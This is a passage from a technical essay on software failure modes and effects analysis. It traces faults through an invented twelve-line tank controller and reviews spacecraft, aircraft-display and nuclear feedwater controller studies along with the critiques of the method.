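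VDA's advice on occurrence is less consistent. Its description of FMEA keeps all three scores (severity, occurrence and detection) and has the team revise the last two after improving the design. Yet its chapter on event trees, which are diagrams of what could follow from a starting event, states that software has no reliable failure probabilities, so a quantitative estimate is impossible in most cases. A team can still use the occurrence score to record its judgement, but should not treat it as a measurement. Another method in the same volume, a review of proposed design changes, avoids this problem because its users rate each risk as high, medium or low according to the possible effects and generally ignore how often the failure might happen.

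### Evidence from spacecraft, aircraft and cars

The study by Lutz and Woodhouse is a good place to start judging whether the method is worth using, which a constructed example cannot show. In the mid-1990s they applied their data and event worksheets to the requirements of 24 software modules in two spacecraft systems. They then worked backward from the failures that worried them to see whether anything could cause those failures.

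The worksheets exposed some requirements that were ambiguous, inconsistent or missing. More importantly, the analysis found four significant issues that the projects had not resolved, involving complex interfaces between systems and dependencies that nobody had anticipated. Lutz and Woodhouse argued that this challenged some current views about the limits of SFMEA.

Finding four issues in 24 modules matters because a single unresolved issue of this kind can threaten a spacecraft. It is hard to say how much SFMEA contributed, since the four came from the forward and backward searches together, and the worksheets alone might not have been enough to establish which failures could really happen.

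A later study by Lutz, Helmer and colleagues, *Safety Analysis of Requirements for a Product Family* (1998), gives more detail. It covers aircraft display software, which shows pilots such things as the aircraft's orientation and whether the autopilot is on. The manufacturer was planning a family of displays for different aircraft, and the software was still at the requirements stage. The analysts examined two components in the versions for three aircraft.

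One of their rows dealt with the moment when the software should remove the message "autopilot engaged". They went through four ways in which this event could go wrong:

- The process halts, and the message stays on the screen.
- The program skips the step, and the message stays on the screen.
- The logic is wrong, and the message may stay or other messages may appear by mistake.
- The program uses obsolete data, but a separate failure signal should remove the message anyway.

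The first three could mislead a pilot, while the fourth is harmless because the design already covers it. The analysts could work this out just from knowing what else would act on the message, without finding a fault in the program.

The worksheets listed nine possible hazardous situations, three of particular concern. The autopilot could be on when the display showed it as off, a fault warning could appear by mistake, or an aircraft symbol could stay on the screen after the software should have removed it. The analysts traced each of the three to possible causes and recommended new requirements, including checks that a failure persists before the software reacts to it and checks to stop the display from showing inconsistent information.

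Lutz and colleagues also found a quick way to get the results reviewed. They paired each failure, labeled "what if", with the response they expected, labeled "handled by". For example, if data arrived faster than the software could process them, they expected the software to ignore the excess. An engineer who knew the displays could go through the list and confirm or correct each response. If the existing response looked weak, a better one could become a requirement.

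Before starting the worksheets, the analysts on the same project had modelled the requirements for the same two components and applied a safety checklist to them, with questions such as whether every state could handle a missing input. This produced 34 issues. The project settled eleven by updating its documents, nine were still open, eight had answers in other software or in the design, and six were the analysts' own mistakes. Modelling and the checklist produced more issues than SFMEA, but most of those issues concerned completeness, such as a missing rule for when an icon should reappear, whereas the worksheets identified ways in which the display could endanger an aircraft. A project with enough time has good reason to use both.

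Goddard's automotive work also supports early analysis, but his claim concerns the choice of architecture rather than the number of faults found. He reported that SFMEA showed which arrangements of hardware and software would keep a car safe while limiting the cost of its processors. This is plausible, because a carmaker that knows which failures a cheap processor must survive can pay for only those protections, but the claim comes from the person who developed the technique.

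Space engineers have continued to use the method. Lutz's employer, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds many of NASA's robotic spacecraft, wrote down a standard process for both searches in its *Software Fault Analysis Handbook* (2005), although JPL projects did not have to follow it. NASA's *Failure Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems Recommended Best Practices* (2024) included a functional FMEA among the evidence the agency needs when it reviews the electronics of a crewed spacecraft. Continued use suggests that experienced engineers find the analysis worthwhile, but it doesn't measure how many problems they would otherwise have missed.

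### Why speculation pays at this stage

A functional analysis is largely speculation. The analyst of the tank controller has no evidence that `level` will ever stick, and the programmers may write code in which it never does. But the purpose at this stage is to determine whether the architecture would cope with a failure, and the analyst can do that without finding an actual fault.

The four requirements are enough to show that the tank would overflow if `level` stuck, because both functions that could stop the inflow use `level`. To prove that `level` can stick, someone would have to study the sensor's wiring, the sampling code, the averaging code and how the processor divides its time, and most of these do not exist yet.

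The remedy doesn't depend on the cause either. A second sensor protects the tank whether `level` sticks because of a loose wire, a halted task, a corrupted memory cell or a mistake that no one has thought of. This partly makes up for the lack of a complete list of failure modes, because "value stuck" covers every fault that might freeze a variable, even though nobody can list them all.

Analysing a whole system is also more practical at this level. NASA points out that a system is smaller and more manageable during requirements and preliminary design because it is more abstract.

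Finally, the most effective remedies are still available. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* notes that engineers can do this kind of analysis before anyone has decided whether hardware, software or a person will carry out a function. The results can then help them decide whether to use software at all and where to add backups. For the tank, the best protection against overflow might be a float switch connected directly to the valve, with no program in between. That choice would be much easier to make on paper than after the company had built the controller. Engineers used the same kind of reasoning to find weaknesses in the design of a nuclear plant's feedwater controller.

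The method also has drawbacks. A team can go on imagining failures indefinitely, and each defence it adds can also fail. If the tank's second sensor sticks at 95 per cent, it will close the valve and cut off the factory's supply of liquid. The team then has to weigh a possible overflow against a possible shutdown without knowing how likely either is. For the tank the choice is clear, because an overflow could kill someone while a shutdown only stops production. It would be much less clear if the two failures were similarly severe.

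The UK Ministry of Defence warns that functional analysis is poor at finding hazards that come from particular components or their locations. For example, the tank's two sensors might share a power supply or a cable duct, which a list of functions would not show. VDA adds that the analysis cannot cover states that nobody has specified or modelled, a particular problem for software because its changes of state can be very complicated.

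These gaps matter less to a designer than to someone who has to certify the finished system. The NRC's staff concluded that their nine failure modes could help engineers develop the basis of a design, but might not be suitable for determining how safe a system is. A designer who thinks of six failures and protects against them has improved the tank controller, even if there is a seventh. However, the worksheet cannot show whether the programmers will build those protections correctly. The valve function may have its own sensor on the drawing but still use `level` because of a coding mistake, and an analyst has to examine the code inside the function to find that mistake.

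## Tracing a wrong value through the code

An engineer can recommend a second sensor for the tank's valve in a functional worksheet, but has to read the code to find out whether the valve function depends on that sensor. In a detailed analysis, the engineer follows one wrong value at a time through every line that uses it, until it reaches an output or no longer affects anything. The engineer does the same for each algorithm that could go wrong.

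SAE treats this as a supplement to the functional and interface analyses. It warns that the worksheets from those analyses will often need updating at the same time, because the architecture may have changed since engineers filled them in.

### Matching the code to the machine

The analyst reads pseudocode or source code, but the processor runs machine instructions that a compiler has made from it. A trace on paper is valid only if the two behave alike. SAE therefore sets conditions on the whole project:

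- Programmers use only compilers certified to the standard for their language.
- They avoid features that the standard leaves each compiler's developer to define.
- They turn off the compiler's optimisations, or make sure they fully understand what those do.

Optimisation matters because a compiler may, for example, keep a copy of a variable in the processor instead of fetching it from memory each time. If the value in memory is then corrupted, some lines will use the bad value and others the good copy, and the source code doesn't show which lines use which. SAE wants the analysts involved early because changing the language or compiler is expensive once programmers have started work.

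### Ozarin's six steps

Ozarin, who prefers to analyse code, wanted to know whether one wrong variable could cause a catastrophe or some other serious effect. The NRC's *Research Information Letter 1002*, the review that also produced the list of nine failure modes, sets out his procedure in six steps:

1. Learn how the system and its software work. Ozarin recommends that the people who wrote the code should not analyse it.
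2. Build a database. One table lists the parts of the program, another records what each subroutine does (a subroutine is a named block of code with one job), and another lists the input and output variables.
3. Write down the rules and assumptions.
4. Describe the failure modes, by specifying how each variable could take on a value that harms the subroutines that use it.
5. Determine the effect of each failure on the system, one failure at a time.
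6. Report the findings, so that programmers can make the code more robust in specific places before release.

The tables take time to build, but without them an analyst would have to search the whole program again for every row.

Ozarin (2003), in *Developing Rules for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis of Computer Software*, argued that code-level analysis needs rules to keep it manageable and to make different analysts' results consistent. One useful rule would specify how long to assume a wrong value lasts. If one analyst assumes that a variable is wrong for an instant and another assumes that it stays wrong, they will reach different conclusions about the same line of code.

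### The tank controller in twelve lines

Suppose that the programmers have now written the main part of the tank controller. This invented pseudocode omits the alarms, the watchdog signal, the restart code and the operator's reset. The processor runs all twelve lines every 100 milliseconds:

```
 1   total = total - reading[i]
 2   reading[i] = read sensor A
 3   total = total + reading[i]
 4   i = i + 1, going back to 0 after 9
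 5   level = total / 10
 6   if level < 40 then pump = ON
 7   if level > 60 then pump = OFF
 8   level_b = read sensor B
 9   if level_b and level differ by more than 20 then level_b = level
10   if level_b > 90 then valve = CLOSED
11   if valve = CLOSED then pump = OFF
12   send pump and valve to the equipment
```

Lines 1 to 5 keep the last ten readings from sensor A and average them. To save time, the program keeps a running total, subtracting the oldest reading and adding the newest on each pass instead of adding up all ten. Lines 6 and 7 control the pump.

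Lines 8 to 11 are the valve function, which now has its own sensor, as the functional analysis recommended. The programmer added line 9 because a single false reading from sensor B could close the valve and stop production. If the two sensors disagree badly, the program ignores sensor B and uses `level` instead.

The analyst lists the variables and gives each one failure modes according to its type:

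| Variable | Type | Failure modes | Lines that read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reading` (ten values) | Measured quantity | Too high, too low, stuck | 1, 3 |
| `total` | Calculated quantity | Too high, too low, stuck | 1, 3, 5 |
| `i` | Position in a list | Wrong position, position outside the list | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| `level` | Calculated quantity | Too high, too low, stuck | 6, 7, 9 |
| `level_b` | Measured quantity | Too high, too low, stuck | 9, 10 |
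| `pump` | On or off | Opposite value | 12 |
| `valve` | Open or closed | Opposite value | 11, 12 |

The last column tells the analyst where to look. A wrong `level` can do harm only through lines 6, 7 and 9.

### `level` sticks at 50

The analyst starts with the failure that caused an overflow in the functional analysis. The pump is running, the tank is half full, and `level` sticks at 50 because sensor A has jammed.

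On line 6, 50 is not below 40, so nothing changes. On line 7, 50 is not above 60, so the pump keeps running. Sensor B is working, and for the first two minutes its readings pass through line 9 unchanged because they are within 20 points of `level`. Once the liquid rises above 70 per cent, the two differ by more than 20, and line 9 replaces the correct reading with 50. Line 10 therefore never closes the valve, and line 11 never stops the pump. The tank overflows after five minutes, as it did before the company added a second sensor.

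The drawing still shows two independent sensors, and each line looks reasonable on its own. Someone would see the danger only by following `level` from line 7 to line 9 and on to line 10. A short test could also miss it. If a tester froze `level` at 50 and watched the tank fill to 65 per cent, sensor B would seem to be working. One of the experts the NRC consulted warned that many faults are hard to identify because some other function may mask them.

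Testers can also use the finished row to design a test in which they freeze `level` and let the tank fill past 90 per cent. *Failure Mode & Effects Analysis in Software Development*, which extends a car-industry standard to software designs and code, lists better tests as one benefit of the analysis.

If `level` sticks at 50 while the pump is off, line 6 never starts the pump and the tank runs dry. The same failure mode therefore has severity I or III, depending on whether the pump is running when `level` sticks.

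### `level` is too low

"Too low" looks like one failure mode, but the effect depends on how low. Suppose that `level` is always *e* points below the true level. Line 7 then stops the pump when the true level passes 60 + *e*. Line 9 overrides sensor B whenever *e* is more than 20. Together these give three different outcomes:

| Size of the error, *e* | Example | What happens | System effect |
|---|---|---|---|
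| Up to 20 points | 15 | Pump stops at 75%; sensor B still protects the tank | Tank is fuller than intended |
| More than 20 but less than 40 | 35 | Pump stops at 95%; line 9 has disabled sensor B | Tank fills past the point where the valve should close |
| 40 or more | 45 | `level` never exceeds 55, so the pump never stops; line 9 has disabled sensor B | Tank overflows |

An analyst who tried only an error of 15 points would rate "too low" as minor. The analyst has to work out the limits of 20 and 40 from the conditions on lines 7 and 9. An error of 35 points is the hardest to rate. It causes no spill, so it is harmless under the single-failure assumption, but it removes the protection against an overflow. Nothing would reveal this, because the display would show a level between 40 and 60 per cent, where it should be.

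### `level` is too high for a tenth of a second

The tank is half full and the pump is running when `level` jumps to 100, just after line 5. Line 7 stops the pump. On line 9, sensor B's correct reading of 50 differs from `level` by 50 points, so the program discards it and uses 100. Line 10 closes the valve.

A tenth of a second later, line 5 recalculates `level` and the error is gone. But the valve stays closed, because the earlier analysis required it to stay closed until an operator resets it. If nobody resets it in time, the tank runs dry and production stops. An engineer who investigates will find two healthy sensors, a correct `level` and a closed valve. Line 9 was supposed to prevent needless closures caused by sensor B, but it created a new way for a wrong `level` to cause them.

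An error in `total` is permanent, even if its cause is momentary, because lines 1 and 3 only subtract one reading and add another. Suppose that the tank is at 55 per cent, `total` is 550, and a disturbance flips the bit of `total` worth 512. `total` drops to 38. From then on, `level` is 51.2 points too low, which puts it in the last row of the table, and the tank overflows.

Neither problem is hard to fix. The program can add up all ten readings on every pass, so that an error in `total` lasts only a tenth of a second. It can also average sensor B's own readings to smooth out false ones, and drop line 9. Without line 9, an error in `level` can't disable or close the valve. The valve will still close if sensor B sticks at a high value, which stops production, but that is better than an overflow.

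Both faults depend on choices the programmer made while writing the code. Nobody could have found them from the four requirements, which don't cover a running total or what to do when the sensors disagree.

The listed lines are not always enough to trace a wrong value. If `i` became 12, line 2 would write a sensor reading into memory beyond the end of the list. That memory might be unused, or it might hold `valve`. To find out which, the analyst must know where the compiler has placed each variable. This is one reason SAE expects detailed knowledge of the development tools as well as of the program.

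### Counting the work

The seven variables produce 16 rows, counting the ten readings as one entry. The four algorithms (averaging, controlling the pump, closing the valve and sending the outputs) add 12 more, at ECSS's minimum of three failure modes each. That makes 28 rows for twelve lines of code, and splitting "too low" into three would add more.

A modest control program might have 200 variables. With five failure modes each, they make 1,000 rows. Many systems also have several operating modes, such as startup, normal running, maintenance and shutdown, and a failure's effects can differ between them. SAE requires the analyst to record the consequences for every relevant operating mode, and gives the example of an aircraft's landing gear, where a failure that is harmless in cruise can be serious during landing. SAE wrote this about hardware, but the tank example shows that it applies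 to software too. With four operating modes, the 1,000 rows require 4,000 judgements.

SAE calls software FMEA labour-intensive and ECSS calls it time-consuming and tedious, but neither gives the hours per row or per thousand lines of code, so the total time is hard to estimate. For one person, 4,000 judgements would take 1,000 hours, or about six months, at 15 minutes each, and more than two years at an hour each. The traces above suggest that judgements about any variable that matters would take longer than 15 minutes, and some of the work needs repeating whenever the code changes.

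Even these figures assume that the analyst follows each failure only where it is likely to go. Clark (2013), in *Failure Mode Modular De-Composition*, a doctoral thesis on FMEA for safety-critical electronics, counted what a truly exhaustive analysis would involve. If every failure mode has to be checked against every other component, then *N* components with *f* failure modes each require

*N* × (*N* − 1) × *f*

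checks. For 100 components with three failure modes, that is 29,700. The same formula gives 199,000 for the program with 200 variables. Clark concluded that nobody can do this for anything but a trivial system. Experts instead choose which components to check, usually those along the path of the signal, and FMEA has no rule to tell them how far to look. In the tank program, the signal runs from the sensor through `total` and `level` to the pump. An analyst who kept to that path would find the problem with `total` but might miss a stray write by `i`.

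The analyst can save work by grouping failure modes that have identical consequences, as SAE does, and tracing each group only once. For example, low values in `reading` and `total` both reach the pump and valve through `level`, so the rows for those variables can end at "`level` too low", as long as they also record how long the error lasts.

Leaving code out of the analysis saves even more work. SAE recommends limiting detailed analysis to the safety-critical parts of the software. To do this, the analyst must understand the whole design, including whatever stops the other parts from corrupting the critical ones. A program with good barriers between its parts therefore takes much less work to analyse. Without those barriers, a fault in a routine that prints daily reports could change `total`, and the report routine would have to go into the worksheet too.

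### Is code-level analysis worth the labour?

Most of the sceptics base their case on hardware protection. Memory can store extra bits with each value to detect and repair a flipped bit. A processor can check its arithmetic with a second, simpler calculation, and devices can attach a check code to the data they exchange. SAE holds that if such measures catch all plausible errors before the program uses the result, a detailed analysis will usually not reveal enough to justify its cost. Bowles and Wan chose a controller with little or no hardware protection as their example in *Software failure modes and effects analysis for a small embedded control system*, which fits their advice on when to use detailed analysis.

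This argument holds for one of the two faults in the tank program. Memory that corrects its own errors would have restored the flipped bit in `total` before line 5 used it, so the analyst's trace would have been wasted effort. A periodic memory test would protect less well, because the tank can overflow between tests. SAE considers systems that depend on such tests good candidates for detailed analysis.

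But hardware protection does not help with line 9. When sensor A jams, it sends a valid 50, and the memory stores it correctly. Wrong values can also come from a sensor or from a mistake in the program, and no check code will detect either. The argument for skipping the analysis covers only wrong values that arise inside the computer's hardware.

Goddard, who had come to doubt that detailed analysis was worth the labour, would probably answer that software FMEA was never meant to find line 9. He told the NRC's staff that its aim "is not to verify the quality of the software". In his view, it should show that the architecture will detect hardware or software failures and respond safely, while reviews and tests deal with coding mistakes. He added that working out which part is wrong and carrying on takes much more than detecting a discrepancy. In the tank program, for example, line 9 detects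 that the sensors disagree but then uses the wrong one.

That division of labour makes sense for most coding mistakes, but line 9 changed the architecture by turning two independent protections into one. A worksheet based on the drawing would still list two. Ozarin's objection to relying on the designers' intentions applies here. He wrote that as the level of analysis rises, an FMEA becomes "less accurate, less precise, less tedious, and less time-consuming". SAE agrees that lower-level analysis is generally more faithful to the real system.

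Both sides agree that code-level analysis is more accurate, and Ozarin concedes that it is more tedious. They disagree about how often the extra accuracy is worth the work, and neither side has the figures on labour or faults found to settle the question. Snooke, a researcher who builds tools that automate the tracing, wrote that engineers had considered the method impractical except for "small pieces of highly critical code". That seems a fair description of where the analysis is worth doing by hand.

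ECSS (2012) said that engineers could carry out the analysis at the level of "detailed design, in extreme cases source code". The 2017 revision of the handbook dropped source code from that sentence but kept the instructions for tracing each variable and algorithm from pseudocode. Its list of changes gives no reason for the deletion. The revised text later became a European technical report, CEN's *Space product assurance* (2021). The deletion suggests that ECSS does not want to encourage routine analysis of source code, but it is weak evidence that the method fails.

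The same revision added an alternative that takes less work. For highly critical software, ECSS now says that engineers may need to check the assumptions from earlier phases against the code. In the tank controller, the most important assumption is that the valve function does not depend on `level`. An engineer could search the program for every use of `level` and find line 9 in a few minutes, without filling in any rows. The search would not find the fault in `total`, because nobody had made an assumption about how the program would calculate an average.

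## The analysis of a nuclear plant's feedwater controller

Real control systems are much larger than the twelve-line tank program. Five engineers at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tried FMEA on the digital system that controls the supply of water to the steam generators of a working nuclear plant. They published the analysis in the NRC's *Traditional Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods for Digital Systems* (2008). Other nuclear engineers have since cited it to argue that SFMEA is inadequate for low-level software, so it matters what the team did and did not analyse.

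The NRC had asked the team whether engineers could estimate how likely a digital system is to fail and include that estimate in a risk assessment of the whole plant. The team first used FMEA to learn how the controller worked and which failures the later calculations would have to cover.

### How the controller works

In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the core passes through a steam generator, where it boils a separate supply of water, called feedwater, to drive the turbine. Too little or too much feedwater can cause a reactor trip, which is a rapid shutdown. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with a trip and a loss of feedwater.

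Each reactor at the plant has two steam generators, and each steam generator has its own digital controller, made up of these parts:

- **A main processor and a backup processor.** Both are industrial versions of an ordinary PC, running Windows 3.1. They use identical software and the same sensors, which measure such things as water level, feedwater flow and steam flow.
- **Four device controllers.** These are small computers. One works the main valve, one works a bypass valve for low power, and one sets the speed of the pump. The fourth is a standby for the main valve's controller. They normally pass on the main processor's commands. If that processor fails they use the backup's, and if both fail an operator can take over by hand.
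- **External watchdog timers.** Each processor's program switches a signal on and off as it runs. If the switching stops for about three-quarters of a second, the watchdog signals to the device controllers that the processor has failed.

The designers had already avoided the watchdog problem from the tank example. The external watchdog depends on the control program's own output and trips if either the program or the separate input and output routine stops. Each processor also has a built-in watchdog, but the input and output routine resets it, so it would not trip if the control program hung.

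Each processor has 64 signal channels, a dozen of them spare, reserved or unusable. Most of the analysis consists of asking what would happen if one of these signals were wrong.

### Three levels and six assumptions

The team considered only normal operation at high power, and worked at three levels of detail:

| Level | Parts | Example of a failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The whole controller | No signal, or a low one, to the valves and pump | Water level falls; reactor may trip |
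| Modules | The processors, the device controllers and an optical isolator, each analysed through its signals | Command to the bypass valve is too high | Main valve closes a little to compensate |
| Components | Memory, converters and other parts inside the main processor | Converter for sensor readings produces only zeros | Program detects the loss, and the backup takes over |

The top level needed only four failure modes. The module worksheets fill about 70 pages, and those for the main processor's components alone fill another 26.

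For the module level, the NRC lists six assumptions:

1. "Processor" means the main or backup processor, not the chips inside the device controllers.
2. At the start everything works, the controller is in automatic high-power mode, and the main processor is in charge.
3. The main valve has two positioners, devices that move it to the commanded position. Positioner A is in use, and the system is free to switch to B.
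4. Only one thing has failed. In a few cases of special interest, the team added a second failure.
5. A module's failure modes are the failures of its input and output signals. The failure of a whole module has no row of its own, because some of the signal failures already represent its effects.
6. Signals fail in isolation. If the main processor loses a sensor's reading, for example, the backup still receives it.

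The sixth assumption may be false. The team gave the example of one output wired to two inputs, where a short circuit inside the first input could also disable the second because their pins are connected. The team did not have enough detail about the plant's circuits to rule this out. The plant's engineers had relied on the same assumption in an earlier hazard analysis.

The team treated software as a closed box too, and counted a component as failed when its software failed. The worksheet for the main processor has two rows for the application software, the program that controls the feedwater. In one, the program seems to run normally but sends wrong output, and nothing detects it. In the other, the program hangs, which the watchdog can detect. By comparison, the twelve lines of the tank program produced 28 rows.

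### What the team found

Several findings concern contacts, which are switches that carry yes-or-no signals. The contact on channel 19 shows whether the reactor has tripped, and stays closed until it does. If the contact fails open, the main processor receives a false trip signal and closes the main valve, as it would after a real trip. The team assumed that this would cause a real trip, which would test the plant's safety systems unnecessarily and cost its owner money. It suggested that a different design might avoid the problem.

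The detailed worksheet is less definite about channel 19. It mentions a validation period for the signal and describes the valve closing in error only when the reactor power reading is also invalid. A false trip might therefore require two failures, although another column in the same row states flatly that a trip will occur.

Channel 21, which carries the signal that the turbine has tripped, may have the same weakness, but the plant's documents contradicted each other about how the channel is used. According to one passage, the processors close the main valve when they receive the signal, while according to another, the feedwater control does not use the channel.

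Another contact shows the main processor whether the pump's controller is in automatic or manual. When an operator runs the pump by hand, the processor stops calculating a speed and copies the controller's output instead. If the contact fails open, the processor starts copying the controller while the controller is still in automatic and following the processor. Because each follows the other, neither controls the pump, and its speed may drift with no direct indication to the operators.

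The standby controller can cause trouble in a similar way. It monitors the output of the main valve's controller and takes over if that output disappears. If the output is fine but the standby's own input fails and reads zero, the standby sends the valve the last good command while the healthy controller continues to send its own. The two commands add up to about twice the correct value, and the valve opens too far. If no operator steps in, the main processor detects the discrepancy and hands over to the backup, which fails for the same reason. The safeguard has the same flaw as line 9 of the tank program.

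The most instructive finding is a possible failure of the optical isolator, which converts the watchdog's signal to light and back so that the two sides have no electrical connection. The watchdog restarts its countdown whenever it receives a low signal, so if the isolator's output sticks at low, the countdown never runs out, whatever the processor does. At first this has no effect and sets off no alarm. But if the main processor later hangs, the backup will not take over, and the operators will not know until the loss of control becomes noticeable.

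An analyst who considered only single failures would rate the stuck isolator as harmless. The team saw the danger because it also considered a second failure, as the military standard requires when a failure is undetectable. The plant's own hazard analysis had not covered the isolator's signals.

About 64 other component failures inside the main processor left the system running normally on their own but could matter in combination with something else. For example, the program sets the pump's speed from the higher of two valve signals, one for each steam generator. Losing one signal may make no difference, but losing both produces a wrong speed. For a simplified list of 31 module failure modes, the team counted up to 961 combinations of a first and a second failure.

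The team also found two timing problems: a race condition between two ways of switching to a backup, and a network on which a faulty device could delay messages indefinitely.

All of these findings are predictions from plant documents, not observed failures. In several cases the team's prediction differed from that of the plant's engineers, and the team left the differences to be resolved later. Such disagreement between two competent groups is a reason for caution about any single row.

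### The verdict

The team called FMEA "an excellent tool for learning about and understanding the design" and said it revealed some possible safety weaknesses. However, according to the NRC, FMEA by itself is "not a sufficient tool" for determining how a component's failure affects a complex digital system.

The main reason was that the team found it very hard to predict the effects of even one failure. Every processor and device controller contains software, and their signals are interconnected. One row concerns the contact through which the main processor reports its own health to the backup. If the contact fails closed, the backup receives a signal that the main processor has failed, while the main valve's controller reports that it is working. The team wrote, "We do not know how the B/U CPU handles this contradictory information." ("B/U CPU" is the backup processor.)

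Feedback made prediction even harder. The controller constantly adjusts the valve in response to the water level, so the effect of a wrong signal depends partly on how the water responds, which a worksheet does not calculate. The team also had no standard list of failure modes, and accepted that other analysts might have listed different ones.

In a few cases, the team could determine what the controller would do only by examining the software. In most of these cases, it made assumptions instead of tracing the logic because of the effort involved. The verdict on FMEA therefore partly reflects that decision. An earlier chapter limits the verdict to an FMEA done only by studying reports on the design. This work supports that narrower verdict, but it provides little evidence about an analysis in which somebody reads the code.

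The team wanted analysts to keep using FMEA but combine it with a simulation of the controller, including its software. An outside specialist who reviewed a draft thought that FMEA was meant only to identify immediate effects, not to model how a failure spreads. But under the military standard, analysts must go beyond immediate effects and include the effect on the whole system.

### Where the claim of inadequacy comes from

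The claim about low-level software appears in *Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (2022). Chen, Dinh and colleagues analysed the displays that reactor operators rely on, using a newer method that some of them had helped to develop. The method builds on systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some context, whether or not any part has failed. They discussed SFMEA in a single paragraph, while explaining why engineers need an alternative.

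Chen and colleagues wrote that SFMEA excels at finding "high-level speculative failure modes", but that a detailed version is so complex that the method is "inadequate for low-level software hazard analysis". The two major reasons they gave were that analysts cannot assess a vendor's proprietary source code, and that variables and modules depend on each other so heavily that the consequences of a failure are very difficult to predict. They also listed some smaller problems, such as values that are valid only at certain times. The sentence containing "inadequate" has no citation, but the rest of their paragraph cites only the Brookhaven study.

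That study analysed modules, signals and hardware components, not the variables and algorithms of the control program, so it did not test detailed SFMEA. The NRC also chose not to have the project estimate the risk from software faults, because it did not consider the methods mature. The team assumed that hardware and software fail separately, and acknowledged that the interactions between them needed more research. Six outside specialists had met in May 2007 to review the project's early work. The NRC's *Summary Report of the External Review Panel Meeting on Reliability Modeling* records one expert's objection at that meeting that an analyst who evaluates hardware and software separately cannot capture how they interact.

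The study gives little support to the point about vendor code. The team warned that some information might be proprietary, but it was discussing redundant channels, which are duplicate sets of equipment that do the same job. Analysts looking for failures that could affect several channels at once need to know how the channels communicate, synchronise and vote, and they may not have access to that information. This is a real obstacle, but it concerns the system's design rather than its source code. The team said it left most of the unclear software logic untraced because of the effort involved, not because the information was secret.

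The point about interdependence has better support, because the team struggled with interdependence among the signals passing between modules. It is reasonable to expect similar trouble among hundreds of variables inside a program, though the study does not demonstrate it.

The team reviewed papers on SFMEA and complained that the papers often confused failure modes, causes and effects, or defined them ambiguously. One reviewer of the draft asked for citations to support this, but the published passage still names no papers. The complaint was about how people had applied the method. In response, the team developed a set of generic failure modes to support future software FMEAs, which suggests that it thought the method was worth improving.

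The findings also suggest that high-level analysis does not always work better than low-level analysis. The four top-level failure modes revealed little about the design, and the team found the problems with the contacts, the standby controller and the isolator only when it examined individual signals. It then recommended a detailed study of the software to identify further failure modes, and noted that analysts might have to read the source code to understand the control logic completely.

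Another passage in the study gives some support to the U.S. Army's case against code-level analysis, which rests partly on how many faults originate in the specification or design. In a review of software failures at American nuclear plants from 1996 to 2005, incorrect analysis of the software's requirements was the most common cause, accounting for 36 per cent. A specialist on the NRC's review panel said that, in NASA's experience, most mission failures involving digital controls came from design errors exposed by unexpected conditions, and that testing had probably removed the coding errors beforehand. If so, low-level analysis may often examine the code when the fault is in the requirements or design, a problem that would remain even if the analysis were done properly.

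The weak citation might be a numbering mistake. Chen and colleagues never cite the next entry in their bibliography, a 2008 paper by Ozarin on SFMEA for interfaces. They may have meant to cite it for some or all of these points, but this is only a guess. The source they do cite shows that failures are hard to trace between modules, so their case against tracing failures through code still needs evidence from code.

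## Variables that depend on one another

One of the two main objections that Chen and colleagues raised is that variables depend on one another. This is easy to demonstrate on the tank controller, where only a handful of variables is enough to produce a wrong worksheet.

### A safeguard that uses the same wrong value

Take the controller as its designers first planned it, with one sensor. An analyst might write this row for the pump function:

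| Worksheet column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Pump does not stop above 60% |
| Causes | Stop command missing; `level` stuck at 50% |
| Compensating provision | Inlet valve closes above 90% |
| System effect | Pump suffers damage; production stops |
| Severity | III |

The row is right for the first cause, because `level` still follows the liquid and the valve closes. It is wrong for the second cause, because the valve function also reads `level`, as the functional analysis showed.

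The single-failure assumption makes this mistake easy. An analyst who has supposed that the pump function failed treats the valve function as healthy, which it is, but can overlook that its input is wrong.

A reviewer can catch the error without studying the whole program. Beside each compensating provision, the reviewer writes down the variables it reads, and then looks for them in the causes column. Here `level` appears in both places, so the row has to become two:

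| Cause | Compensating provision | System effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command missing | Inlet valve closes above 90% | Pump suffers damage; production stops | III |
| `level` stuck at 50% | None: the valve function also reads `level` | Tank overflows | I |

The reviewer also has to check where each variable gets its value. In the twelve-line program, the valve function reads `level_b`, which nobody would list as a cause of pump failure. The reviewer will find nothing in the comparison unless they trace `level_b` back to line 9, which can copy `level` into it. They have to follow every such assignment back to a sensor or a constant.

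Chen and colleagues list variables that affect several modules as a minor problem of SFMEA. In the tank example, one such variable determines whether the result is a damaged pump or a fatal overflow.

A petrol tank in England overflowed in a similar way in December 2005. *Buncefield*, a report by the British regulators' Competent Authority Strategic Management Group, says the tank had a gauge that employees used to monitor filling and an independent switch that was meant to shut operations down automatically. From about 3 a.m. the gauge's reading stayed the same while petrol kept flowing in at the same rate, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006). The tank should have been full by 5.20. A diagram of the accident by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, shows that the alarms used the gauge's signals, so the stuck gauge disabled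 them too. The independent switch was in the wrong position. Explosions and fire followed the overflow.

Those failures were in instruments rather than code, but a worksheet that listed the alarms as protection against a stuck gauge would have contained the same error as the first table.

### Dependencies the analyst knows about

A wrong value can be hard to trace even when the analyst has a complete diagram of the connections. Betancourt, Birla and colleagues (2011) illustrated this with four units of a program in *Suitability of Fault Modes and Effects Analysis for Regulatory Assurance*, a joint study by the NRC and the French institute IRSN. Unit A passes its results to unit B, and so on through C and D to an output. If A's result is wrong, the consequence depends on how B behaves and on everything that has happened to B so far. B may detect the bad value and run without it for a few samples,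 in which case the failure goes no further.

Suppose that the tank's programmers put a checking routine between `level` and the valve function in the one-sensor design. The routine rejects any value outside 0 to 100. It reuses the last good value for up to five passes through the program, and on the sixth it closes the valve. With the tank half full, the single failure mode "`level` too high" now has several outcomes:

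- `level` reads 95 for one pass. The value is in range, so the valve closes.
- `level` reads 130 for five passes. The routine rejects every value, and the valve stays open.
- `level` reads 130 for six passes. The valve closes.

The larger error does less harm if it is brief. The outcome also depends on earlier readings. If the routine has just rejected three readings for some other reason, a `level` of 130 closes the valve on the third pass instead of the sixth.

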